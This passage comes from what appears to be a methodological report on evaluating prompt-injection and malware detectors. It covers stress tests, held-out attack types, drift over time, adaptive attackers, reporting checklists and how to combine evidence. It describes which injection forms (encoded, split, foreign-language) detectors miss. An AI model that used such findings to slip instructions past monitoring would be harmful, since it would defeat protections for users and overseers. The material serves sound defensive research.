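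Feature permutation is an ablation without retraining, so it measures which features the trained detector relies on, not which features a detector needs. Agreement between classifiers can sometimes hint at interactions. Kappa is 0.45 to 0.56 for the three pairs of classifiers, which the report takes as a sign that each classifier contributes something of its own. But a classifier can also disagree with the others because it is often wrong. To find out whether all three are worth keeping, Goehausen and Sousa would have to remove them one at a time and in pairs, retrain the rest, and compare the results at the same false positive rate.

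## What do stress tests add?

Controls and ablations can show whether a score is sound and which part of the system produced it, but only under the conditions of the test. A stress test changes those conditions, for example by using attacks of a kind new to the detector, and measures the system again.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tie each stress test to a "contract", an explicit claim about how a model should behave that the test could refute. An ordinary test on held-out cases checks only the claim that the model will do equally well on more cases from the same source. The claim that a detector works in any language is broader, and only a test in other languages can refute it.

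D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for images, language and medical records, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed. The models had nearly the same held-out scores but behaved very differently on stress tests. Researchers should therefore stress-test several trained copies of a detector, because a single copy may be unusually good or bad.

### What a stress test can change

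| Condition changed | Claim it tests | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Attack family | The detector recognises kinds of attack it has not trained on | It knows particular attacks and not what they have in common |
| Generator | The result does not depend on what made the cases | The detector may rely on artifacts of the first generator |
| Time | The detector keeps working after its training data ends | It needs retraining, and the speed of the decline suggests how often |
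| Base rate | Enough alarms are real when attacks are rare | The false positive rate is too high for this use |
| Language or format | The detector works on other languages, code or legal text | Users should restrict it to the forms it can handle |
| Real instead of synthetic data | The result carries over to real use | The synthetic cases differ from real ones, or the two sets define an attack differently |
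| An attacker who adapts | The defence holds against someone who knows about it | The score applies only to attackers who do not react to the defence |

Testing each condition separately helps identify what went wrong. In PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim found that a detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code, though it missed hardly any elsewhere. A simpler detector based on word frequencies still caught attacks in legal text, but flagged 25.2% of the harmless legal prompts. A single score for all unfamiliar topics would have hidden the difference between these two failures.

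The researcher should also check that the changed cases are still attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) gave two language models documents containing hidden instructions to see which instructions worked. Biswas also ran the same documents without the instructions and subtracted the rate at which the models showed the intended behaviour anyway. The tested detectors had missed most of the instructions that worked.

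### Withholding whole attack types

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Mirza Akhi generated 5,441 prompts of 16 kinds. Most consist of a task, a short quoted document and an inserted instruction. Harmless and malicious instructions both appear inside the document and after it, so an instruction's position is a poor predictor of its label.

Akhi trained a classifier on these prompts with three random seeds. With a random split, it got every prompt right in all three runs. In a second test, Akhi withheld three attack types from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, plus or minus 3.3. The table gives the results by type from a repeat of the second test, in which accuracy was 75.3%.

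| Prompts in the test | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks (withheld) | 300 | 18.2% |
| Split attacks (withheld) | 180 | 88.1% |
| Attacks in other languages (withheld) | 8 | 75.0% |
| Familiar attacks inside the document | 190 | 100% |
| Familiar attacks after the document | 133 | 100% |
| Harmless instructions inside the document | 161 | 78.5% |
| Other harmless prompts | 257 | 100% |

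The 75.5% needs a baseline, because 66% of the test prompts are attacks. A rule that flags every prompt would have an accuracy of 66.0% and an F1 of 79.5%, which is higher than the classifier's 77.9%.

The 3.3 is the standard deviation over the three runs, not a confidence interval. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average accuracy extends about 8 points either side. That interval doesn't account for the choice of attack types. The classifier detected 18% of one withheld type and 88% of another, so its score on a fourth could be almost anything. Withholding each type in turn would better show the range of scores, just as Gate AI's evaluation leaves out one dataset at a time.

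### Overlap or new attack types?

The 24.5-point gap between the two tests could be due to the removal of the three attack types or to the reduced overlap with training text. In the random split, 70.1% of the held-back prompts share their opening characters with a training prompt, so the classifier may have recognised familiar text. The other test has much less of this overlap because its documents, attack wordings and harmless instructions are all new.

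The results by type roughly separate the effect of overlap from that of new attack types. In the repeated runs, 24.7% of the answers were wrong. Missed attacks of the withheld types account for 21.9 points, and false alarms on harmless instructions inside documents account for the other 2.8. The classifier caught every attack of a familiar type, even with new wording. Overlap therefore seems to explain about 3 points of the gap, and the new attack types nearly all the rest.

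This estimate is imperfect because the test prompts may still share some of the 12 task templates with the training prompts. But harmless and malicious prompts open with the same templates, so recognising one does little to help the classifier predict the label. For the same reason, the 70.1% figure shows that the prompts are repetitive, but not how much the repetition helped the classifier.

Another experiment supports the estimate. When Akhi added 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data, accuracy on the harmless prompts and the remaining attacks of these types rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The amount of other training data made no clear difference. The classifier also caught every attack built from phrases and encodings absent from the 24 examples, so it had not simply memorised their templates.

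Akhi wrote 200 more prompts with new structures, half of them harmless. On these, the 24 examples raised the classifier's detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but reduced the share of harmless encoded prompts it classified correctly from 92.0% to 9.3%. Every encoded prompt in the training data was an attack, so the classifier had learned to flag encoding itself rather than malicious intent.

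The same problem affects ProtectAI v2, a public detector that caught all 300 encoded attacks in the main test but got only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts right. A test with a new attack type therefore needs harmless cases in the same form.

### From synthetic to real data

Akhi also tried the classifier on a public collection of human-written prompts from the company deepset. It caught 22.2% of the 60 attacks (a Wilson interval of roughly 14% to 34%) and raised no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. The low detection rate may mean that synthetic training prompts are unlike what people write. It may also mean that the collection uses an unusual definition of an attack, since two ProtectAI detectors also caught fewer than half of these attacks, while a detector trained on other prompts from the collection caught 98.3%. Checking this would require reading the missed prompts. Human-written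 examples are also not the same as attacks recorded in real use.

Shire and Kim tested for false alarms using two sets of harmless prompts, one on security-related topics from public collections and one curated to resemble attacks. Their best detector, with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test, flagged about a third of the public prompts. Training on more harmless prompts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on the curated set but left many on the public one.

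They then tried every possible threshold, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. Since they had chosen these prompts to be difficult, the detector would probably flag a far smaller share of prompts in ordinary use. The result still shows that improvement on a synthetic stress test may not carry over to real text.

Synthetic tests can also give a misleading picture of attackers' abilities. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which language model agents tried to break defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of stylised exercises but only 13% of real implementations. Another model scored 54% and 21%, so it did worse on the exercises but better on the real implementations. Newer models would do better on both, but the reversal is a reason not to choose between models on stylised tasks alone.

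### Tests over time

Malware changes constantly, so a detector trained this year may miss next year's. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors were inflated, partly because researchers had incorrectly split old and new apps between training and testing.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, repeated the work with 259,230 apps. They trained detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of the next four years. Every training app predates every test app, the harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same months, and about 10% of the apps are malware, which is close to estimates for real use. They summarise the monthly scores as the area under time:

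AUT = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ (P(k) + P(k+1))/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here P(k) is the score in month k and N is the number of months. A detector with a perfect score in every month has an AUT of 1. The table compares DREBIN with DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

| Test | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds from all five years (F1) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2015 (AUT of F1) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
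| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The length of the test can change the conclusion. In the 2018 study, the neural network's performance seemed to decline less over time than that of older methods. Kan and colleagues found the same over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61), but the advantage disappeared over four years.

The base rate also has a large effect on F1. For a version of DREBIN trained mostly on malware, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.80 when the share of malware in the test rose from 10% to 90%, even though the detector caught about the same share of the malware in both cases.

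Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) later found in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that these precautions are not enough. They compared two datasets that follow the rules and cover the same years, and five detectors all did better on the same one. They attribute part of the problem to temporal luck, where a detector's score depends on which years the researcher picks. On one dataset, the detector MalScan scored 0.83 and DREBIN 0.80 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. With the three earlier pairs of years, MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.53 and DREBIN between 0.63 and 0.75. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several such pairs.

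The source of the apps can matter as much as their age. DREBIN's F1 was 0.776 when trained and tested on apps from Google Play, but 0.265 when Chow and colleagues tested it on apps from other markets. When the harmless apps came from one source and the malware from the other, as in Arp and colleagues' experiment, its F1 was 0.899. Swapping the sources in the test reduced the F1 to 0.082. A stress test like this can expose an artifact that raises the score on the ordinary test.

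In *Moirae* (August 2026), detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 declined in the same way. The accuracy of one fell from 92.5% on apps from 2017 to 61.5% on apps from 2021. Moirae, which uses language model agents without training them on malware samples, kept its accuracy between about 87% and 92%, but its recall had dropped to about 77% by 2021. Its language models were also almost certainly trained on text from after 2021, and that text may have described the later malware. A fair test of whether Moirae declines over time would use apps from after the models' training cutoff.

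### Weak attacks

A defence can also pass a stress test because the attack was poor. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. These attacks make small changes to an image so that the classifier gets it wrong. For each attack, the researchers drew a curve of the classifier's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. They then measured how close the attack came to the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image:

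optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, A* is the area for the best results combined, and A₀ is the area if accuracy never fell. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never works scores 0%.

On a standard set of small images, the original version of the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while the version in a popular software library scored 26%. The library's version restarts its search more often by default, so it used up its permitted queries before it could try smaller changes. In a test with larger images, however, the original version scored 36.2% and another library's version scored 95.9%.

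The weak version of APGD still fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of the small images when the size of the change was unlimited. The problem appears when the permitted change is small, so a control that checked only whether the attack worked at all would have missed it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that a classifier that looks robust against a suboptimal attack may be easy to fool with a better one. A paper should therefore report the attack's implementation, settings and query limit.

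### Attackers who adapt

Defences tested only against fixed attacks tend to be overrated. An attacker who knows the defence can use the same attacks and also look for new ones, so the measured attack success rate is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the success rate of the best such attacker.

Re-evaluations usually find defences less robust than originally claimed. Talluri summarises a 2020 re-evaluation of more than 50 defended image classifiers, in which all but one proved less robust than first reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. That study used a fixed set of stronger attacks, so attackers who adapt to each defence could do even better. For language models, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several defences whose original evaluations overestimated their robustness. Such testing is still limited in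 the studies of AI agents that Baek and colleagues reviewed.

Averaging over attacks understates the risk because attackers choose the one that works best. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 image classifiers, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where average results had improved. A paper should report both worst-case and average results, how much the testers knew about the defence, and how much time and how many attempts they had. If nobody tested the defence against an adaptive attacker, the claim should cover only fixed attacks, as Shire and Kim state for PIDS-Bench.

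### How to report a stress test

Researchers should name their stress tests before running them. Otherwise, they could run ten and publish only the three with good results. They should also fix the detection threshold in advance. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset, then kept it for all the other tests. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Trying other thresholds afterwards, as Shire and Kim did, can show whether better tuning would have helped, but the paper should label this as a separate analysis.

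Many stress tests are small, so each needs its own score and interval. Akhi's test has only eight attacks in other languages, and if the classifier catches six, the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%. Biswas gives an interval for the miss rate in every test and omits the measure of a detector's confidence in its misses when it had fewer than ten misses.

If a condition can worsen gradually, the paper should show performance across the whole range. The DREBIN detector averaged 0.50 over four years, but it scored 0.72 in the first year and 0.39 in the last. Someone who retrains every year mainly needs the first-year score.

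Stress test results should stay out of the headline average because the average depends on how many stress cases the researcher chooses to include. In the repeated runs, Akhi's classifier caught every familiar attack and about 45% of the attacks of withheld types. Its overall recall was 67% because 60% of the test attacks were of withheld types. If only 10% had been, the same classifier's overall recall would have been 94%. Reporting the 100% and 45% separately avoids this problem.

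### When is a test too hard?

Someone can always invent a harder test, and almost any defence will fail a hard enough one. If every failure counted against a paper, no defence could pass. Rando and colleagues explain that this is a particular problem for language models because an attacker can send them any text, whereas research on image classifiers had an agreed limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel. Even the definition of an attack can be unclear. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful text produces harmful output but reveals no meaningful new weakness.

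A stress test can refute a paper's claim only if it falls within that claim and the threat model. If a paper claims that a detector catches six known types of attack in English, a failure on French prompts does not refute it, though the result is useful to anyone with French users. The same failure would refute a claim that the detector stops prompt injection. Authors who want to test less can narrow their claim, provided that they also use the narrower claim in the title and abstract.

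Researchers also have to state the claim before the test. Otherwise they could exclude every failure from the threat model afterwards, and no test could count against the defence. The threat model must be realistic too. If researchers assume that attackers get only one attempt, their result will be of little use to a company whose customers can send as many messages as they like.

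## What do existing rules ask for, and what do papers report?

Researchers planning an evaluation can consult several published lists of what to report. Some describe common mistakes and how to avoid them, and others are checklists for authors to fill in. Together, the five below address many of the issues that arise in security evaluations on synthetic data, although they were not designed for such evaluations.

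### Five sets of rules

Two of the lists come from security research. Arp and colleagues, who showed that malware detectors can learn to recognise app stores, describe ten pitfalls of machine learning in security and recommend ways to avoid each. Evertz and colleagues describe nine pitfalls of security research with language models, such as leakage and unclear model versions.

The other three come from elsewhere. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items for scientific studies that use a model's performance as evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The standard covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. Bean and colleagues end their review of language model benchmarks with a checklist for people who build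 new ones.

| Requirement | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues | REFORMS | STREAM | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals or similar | No | No | Yes, and how authors calculated them | Yes, and the number of runs | Yes, for all primary scores |
| Ablations | No | One option for finding artifacts | No | Results, or a statement that there are none | No |
| Leakage checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
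| Controls | Simple baselines | Changed inputs, as another option for finding artifacts | Appropriate baselines | Human or other baseline | Separate tests of side skills, such as following a format |
| Disclosure of synthetic data | Limits of the dataset | Share of synthetic training data | Source of all data | No | Quality checks on generated cases |
| Threat model | Yes, usually with an adaptive attacker | No | No | Yes | No |
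| Binding | No | No | Only where a journal requires it | No | No |

STREAM is the only one without a leakage check. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity would be fairly easy, but they would have to add a leakage check first. Otherwise a company could report how many planted vulnerabilities its model found and get full marks without mentioning that the model's training data probably included descriptions of the original flaws.

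STREAM is also the only one with a separate criterion for ablations. Evertz and colleagues mention ablations as one way to check whether a model relies on artifacts.

None of the five asks for a control experiment in the strict sense, meaning one whose outcome is known beforehand. Most ask for baselines, but a baseline would not have shown Ahmed and Abbas that their attack texts never reached the models.

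The rules on synthetic data are also weak. Evertz and colleagues want authors to state how much of the training data is synthetic and how it differs from real data, but they don't ask for the same information about test data. REFORMS asks where the data came from and how it was labelled. A careful author would describe the generator, but others might write only "simulated".

REFORMS may not apply to a paper about a new detector. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research that mainly develops machine learning methods, and many security papers do exactly that. But they add that parts of the checklist can still help when a benchmark influences how people use a method but doesn't represent real problems. Synthetic security benchmarks often fit that description.

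Baek and colleagues point out that an AI agent can behave differently with the same model and prompt if its memory or its tools' responses change. They therefore want papers on agents to also document the tool versions and permissions and the starting state of the memory and environment, and to include a record of each run. For tests of defences, they want papers to report the effect on ordinary tasks and how much time, how many model calls and how much human attention the defence requires.

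### Which rules are binding?

Arp and colleagues call testing against attackers "a mandatory component in security research", but only conferences and journals can require it. Evertz and colleagues say they do not intend their guidelines as a fixed checklist. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that journals could require REFORMS, but would still let authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a study.

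NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results, and that over 75% did after the checklist was introduced. Sharing them was optional, so a question on a form may be enough to change what many authors do. However, this compares two years without a control group, and other changes in the field could explain part of the increase. Sharing code and data also does not make a result valid. The NeurIPS checklist that Kapoor and colleagues examined has no question about which population a claim covers, which is central to a test on synthetic data.

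A rule can also be binding without anyone checking compliance. The Transparency and Openness Promotion standards, which journals can adopt, have three levels for code and data:

1. Authors state whether the materials are available.
2. Authors put them in a trusted repository by the time of publication.
3. The journal confirms before publication that they produce the reported results.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example from each end of this scale. Researchers requested data for 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share it on request, and did not receive it for 93% of them. At the strict end, two editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results in a special issue on predicting children's lives. They succeeded for 7 of the 12 papers and had difficulty even installing the right versions of the software.

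### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM has 28 criteria: three on the threat, nine on how the evaluators built and graded the test, three on how they got the model to perform at its best, three on its results, five on human or other baselines, and five on interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for a language model as judge, so a single test usually has to meet about 20.

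A report gets 1 point for a criterion if it includes essentially all the information required for full credit, 0.5 if it includes only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's original paper already contains it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion that applies.

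| Criterion | Minimum (0.5 points) | Full credit (1 point) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure such as a standard error | Also the number of runs, with the uncertainty given in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph |
| Ablations | Results under major changes that matter for safety, such as fewer safeguards or different tools, or a statement that there were no such tests | Also summary statistics for those results, or a reason for not running the tests |

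A company can therefore get full credit for ablations without running any, as long as it explains why it ran none. This is reasonable for a standard that measures only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard if the report gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws.

Suppose someone applied STREAM's criterion for uncertainty to the running example. Reporting only that the detector caught 95% of attacks would earn nothing. Adding the ordinary interval of 92.4% to 96.7% would earn half a point, and adding that the team ran the test once would earn the rest. But this interval is much too narrow, because the 400 prompts come from only 20 templates. The better interval of 83% to 99% would earn the same score, since STREAM lets evaluators choose the method.

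The example answer for ablations also has a weakness. In it, an invented model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. The score then rises to 63.7% with more computing resources and the best of five attempts instead of the average. The last step changes two things, so readers cannot tell which one produced the extra 11 points. Taking the best of five would raise the score even if the extra resources did nothing.

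Other criteria are stricter than common practice in security papers. One is whether the report states which results would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the evaluators decided this before the test. Another is whether anyone compared an automated grader with human graders or a second automated grader, and how well they agreed. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the company can share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

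### What the surveys found

Four of the reviews that the report has already drawn on also show how far published work follows such rules.

| Survey | Papers | Selection | Reviewers per paper | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | 30 | Chosen as representative of ten years at four security conferences | 2 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.83 |
| Evertz and colleagues | 72 | All relevant papers found at eight security and software conferences, 2023–2024 | 2 | Mean Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
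| Bean and colleagues | 445 | All relevant papers found at six machine learning and language conferences, 2018–2024 | 1, with a second for 46 papers | Mean Brennan–Prediger kappa 0.52 |
| Baek and colleagues | 22 | Attack studies on AI agents with public code, data or prompts, 2022–2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

Only Bean and colleagues counted how often papers deal with uncertainty, and they found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of the benchmark papers. Neither Arp and colleagues nor Evertz and colleagues include missing uncertainty intervals among their pitfalls, so their surveys do not show how common these intervals are in security research. None of the four counts ablations or control experiments with a known outcome.

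Arp and colleagues found at least three of their ten pitfalls in every paper they reviewed. In 90% of the papers, the data did not fully represent the real problem, and in 73% the model had at least some access to information it would not have in practice. More than half had an inadequate threat model, relied on laboratory tests without discussing their limits, or used unsuitable performance measures. For some pitfalls, the reviewers often could not judge whether a paper was affected because it did not explain how the data were split or how the settings were chosen.

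Every paper in the survey by Evertz and colleagues has at least one of their nine pitfalls. The most common is an unclear model version, which affects 62 of the 72 papers at least in part. Thirty-four papers apply findings about particular models to others without enough evidence. In 24, inputs are or probably are too long for the model, so part of the text gets cut off. When the task is finding vulnerabilities, the missing part may contain the flaw. Eight of the 15 papers on this task use at least one model that reads no more than 512 tokens, while 42 to 65% of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets are longer than that.

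Authors rarely mention these problems. They discuss 22% of the pitfalls that Arp and colleagues found and 15.7% of those that Evertz and colleagues found. The second figure makes authors look less candid than they are, because it includes 62 papers with an unclear model version, none of which discusses that problem. An author who noticed the omission would normally add the version instead of discussing it. Without this pitfall, the share rises to about 21%, close to Arp and colleagues' 22%.

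Evertz and colleagues classified ten papers as training a model on text or code from other language models. None discusses the risk of model collapse, in which models trained on generated data produce less varied output and make more errors. To demonstrate model collapse, they trained a small code model on 50,000 Python samples, then trained each new version on the output of the last. Over ten generations, the output became less and less like the original code, and its quality became more erratic. A paper that trains a detector once on generated prompts runs a much smaller risk, but it should still say where the prompts came from. The survey did not count papers that use generated data only for testing.

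For AI agents, the main gap is in testing defences. Only seven of the 22 attack studies that Baek and colleagues examined also test a defence, and 16 of the 22 cover only single agents. The studies are also hard to combine because they measure different things. For example, agents connected in a chain are particularly vulnerable in a study of tampered messages, but leak relatively little in a study of private data. Both results can be right, because the attackers have different powers and goals.

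### How reliable are the surveys?

The 30 papers that Arp and colleagues studied are not a random sample, so the percentages don't carry over directly to all security research. Evertz and colleagues avoided this problem by trying to include every relevant paper at their eight conferences. Their results describe those conferences well for those two years, but journals, workshops and company reports might be better or worse.

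Bean and colleagues used a language model to reduce 2,189 candidate papers to 522 before people read them. In a check on 50 papers, this filter had an F1 of 84%, so it probably discarded some papers that belonged in the survey. Their sample also contains few security papers, and people who build general benchmarks may follow different practices from people who test detectors.

Baek and colleagues included only studies that had released code, data or other materials, so their sample cannot be used to estimate how many studies share them. The studies in the sample may also be better documented than those in the field as a whole. Baek and colleagues state that their findings describe only the studies they selected.

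Agreement between reviewers was moderate in the two largest surveys. The Brennan–Prediger kappa has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but it sets the agreement expected by chance at 1/q, where q is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0.52 means two reviewers agreed 76% of the time on a question with two possible answers, or 64% with four. Most of the 445 papers had only one main reviewer, so another reviewer might have answered many questions differently. The 16% figure for uncertainty is probably more reliable than most, because it is easier to see whether a paper contains an interval than to judge whether its definition of reasoning is controversial.

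In the survey by Evertz and colleagues, two people rated each paper independently and then discussed their differences. Only 25 of the 648 ratings had to go to a larger group. The final ratings should therefore be better than a kappa of 0.55 suggests, although discussion can also make two people agree on the wrong answer. Evertz and colleagues publish only totals, to protect authors' reputations, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

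Agreement was higher in the survey by Arp and colleagues partly because they refined the definitions of the pitfalls during the review and twice reassessed the papers they had already reviewed. Reviewers who applied the final definitions to new papers might agree less often.

Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 of the papers' authors and received 49 replies, covering 13 of the 30 papers. All who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one pitfall, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings. Those who replied may have been unusually sympathetic, but their remaining disagreement shows that some ratings are open to dispute.

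A paper with a pitfall can still reach a correct conclusion. The pitfall's effect may sometimes be tiny, as Roth found for scaling with test data. Arp and colleagues stress that all 30 papers make valuable contributions, and Evertz and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations of what can go wrong, not as estimates of the typical damage.

### The case against checklists

One objection to reporting rules is that authors will follow them without improving the research. Le gives the example of an earlier review that was a starting point for Le's own. All 49 of its references were correct, but its account of how the reviewers chose the papers was not credible. It gave the numbers that reporting rules ask for, with 200 papers screened, 150 excluded and 50 included, but did not support them. Those numbers would mean that the reviewers rejected no papers after reading them in full.

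McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They ask what expertise the writers of the test questions had and whether anyone independently reviewed the test answers, rather than whether a report describes how the evaluators developed the test. REFORMS asks authors to justify their choices and give the page where each item appears. Both approaches make empty responses easier to spot, but someone still has to read the responses, and a poor method can still satisfy a specific question. The interval in the running example would pass under most of these rules.

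Another objection is that reporting standards add work. Kapoor and colleagues accept that another set of standards may seem burdensome, but argue that errors have been so common across fields that something has to be done. They removed items that would apply to only a few studies. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many can be met in a few sentences.

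The effort required varies greatly between items. Naming the model version or giving an interval takes minutes if the researcher kept good records, but finding realistic data can take years. Among authors who replied to Arp and colleagues, 62% thought that unsuitable performance measures were easy to avoid, and 62% thought the same of choosing settings on the test data. They thought that most other pitfalls took more effort. Effort is therefore a good argument against demanding real attack data from every paper, but not against demanding an interval.

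Le's guide to security research does not follow one of its own reporting rules. It says that a review should report its full search record, but acknowledges that the review in the same paper omits the exact queries, their dates and the number of results. The rule may be too demanding, though Le plans to release the record later. The rule was still useful, because Le had to tell readers what was missing.

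Checklists can also suit early work poorly. A team with a new kind of attack may have only a few examples, no established baseline and no idea yet which parts of the method matter. If reviewers treated every unmet item as a defect, such work would be hard to publish, and researchers might prefer safe topics with standard datasets. Bean and colleagues suggest attaching the completed checklist to the paper with a reason for each skipped item, and they do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item.

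Early work can reasonably leave out ablations if its claims are as modest as its evidence. For example, a team that has tried a new attack on one agent can skip them and say it has shown only that the attack is possible. If the abstract says the attack works on AI agents in general, calling the paper early work no longer justifies leaving out the ablations.

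## How can primary results, controls and stress tests be combined?

The published checklists mostly list what to report, not what to conclude when the results disagree. A detector might have an excellent headline score, fail a control and then do well against a new kind of attack. One workable approach is to consider the evidence in a fixed order:

1. The primary result is the one comparison, named before the test, on which the main claim rests.
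2. Controls check whether that result means what it seems to mean. The leakage audit belongs here too, and so do ablations if the claim is about one part of the system.
3. Stress tests show how far a valid result extends.

In the running example, the primary result could be the share of attacks from templates withheld from training that the detector catches, compared with the share that a simple keyword filter catches. Both would be measured at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

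### Why controls come before stress tests

A stress test usually measures the same endpoint under new conditions, often with the same grader. If that grader is wrong, the stress test results will be wrong too. For example, running Ahmed and Abbas's original grader on more models and tasks would only have produced more false successes.

If a control fails, researchers therefore cannot draw their conclusion until they find the cause, fix it and repeat the primary test. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), a study of how small language models repair their own code, keeps the label "AUDIT-FAILURE" on a result if an audit fails under the rules fixed in advance, even if the result passes every statistical threshold. A verdict under amended rules appears beside the original and does not replace it.

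A failed stress test usually only narrows what researchers can claim. But it can also reveal an artifact, as when Chow and colleagues swapped the sources of harmless and malicious apps and DREBIN's F1 fell sharply. Researchers then have to treat the stress test as a failed control.

Le orders the questions about validity similarly, starting with construct validity because a failure there can invalidate the whole study. Statistical analysis comes last because it is the only part researchers can repair after collecting the data.

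The order given here combines common practices and is not an agreed standard. The closest precedent outside security is *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes software for analysing brain scans. Its six levels of validation put leakage checks and negative controls before tests on outside data, but put robustness to changes in the analysis before all three. In security, a protocol by Ghifiardi and Rachman requires a system to pass seven checks, such as leaking no secrets, before any quality score counts.

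### How much should each result count?

Bayes' rule gives a way to think about this. Suppose there are only two explanations for a detector's high score: it learned to recognise the attack, or it reads an artifact. Each new result changes the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(result | learned the attack) / P(result | reads an artifact)

The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

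| Result | Probability if it learned the attack | Probability if it reads an artifact | Ratio | Updated probability that it learned the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High headline score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Passed control | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 | 88% |
| Success on a second generator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 98% |

The headline score does little to show whether the detector learned the intended signal or an artifact of the synthetic data, because either would produce that score. The control and the test on data from a second generator are more informative because a detector that relies on an artifact would probably fail them.

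If the detector fails the control, the relevant probabilities are 0.05 and 0.8, and the 60% falls to 9%. Success on the second generator would then raise it to only 40%. Even 40% is too high, because whatever caused the failed control might also affect the second test. If the detector instead passes the control and fails on the second generator, the probability falls from 88% to 70%. With these numbers, the detector probably learned something about the attack, but the claim should cover only the first generator.

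The final probability also depends on the starting one. A reader who initially gives the detector a 10% chance of having learned the attack ends at 85% after all three good results, not 98%.

Researchers rarely know the real probabilities, and there may be other explanations, such as wrong labels, so the calculation is most useful for planning. Before running a test, the team can ask how likely a pass would be under each explanation. If a pass is about equally likely under all of them, the test will do little to distinguish between them.

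### When the tests share a generator

The ratios can be multiplied only if each is conditional on the earlier results. The 0.1 in the last row must be the probability that a detector that reads an artifact succeeds on the second generator, given that it has already scored well and passed the control.

Suppose the second generator is a language model that rewrites the same 20 templates. An artifact in the templates may well survive the rewriting, so the right value might be 0.6 instead of 0.1. The ratio would then be 0.7/0.6, or about 1.2, and the probability would rise from 88% to only 89%.

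*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) warns against multiplying the error rates of checkers that fail in the same way, and this applies to graders too. If two graders each accept a false result 5% of the time, both accept it 0.25% of the time when their errors are independent, but 5% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. In the latter case, adding the second grader doesn't reduce the error rate.

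Adding more tasks of the same kind to a benchmark has a similar limit. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) found that language model rankings on MMLU were about as fragile with all 57 of the test's subjects as with seven. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore lists independence from the generating system as a separate quality of evidence, alongside effect size and reproducibility. A security paper can show how independent its tests are by stating which templates, language models and graders they share.

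### Do the results concern the same thing?

Even sound, independent results may not support the overall claim when combined. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from law. A language model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for cases. Both results can be true while a fifth of the final memos omit a decisive case, because neither study measured omissions.

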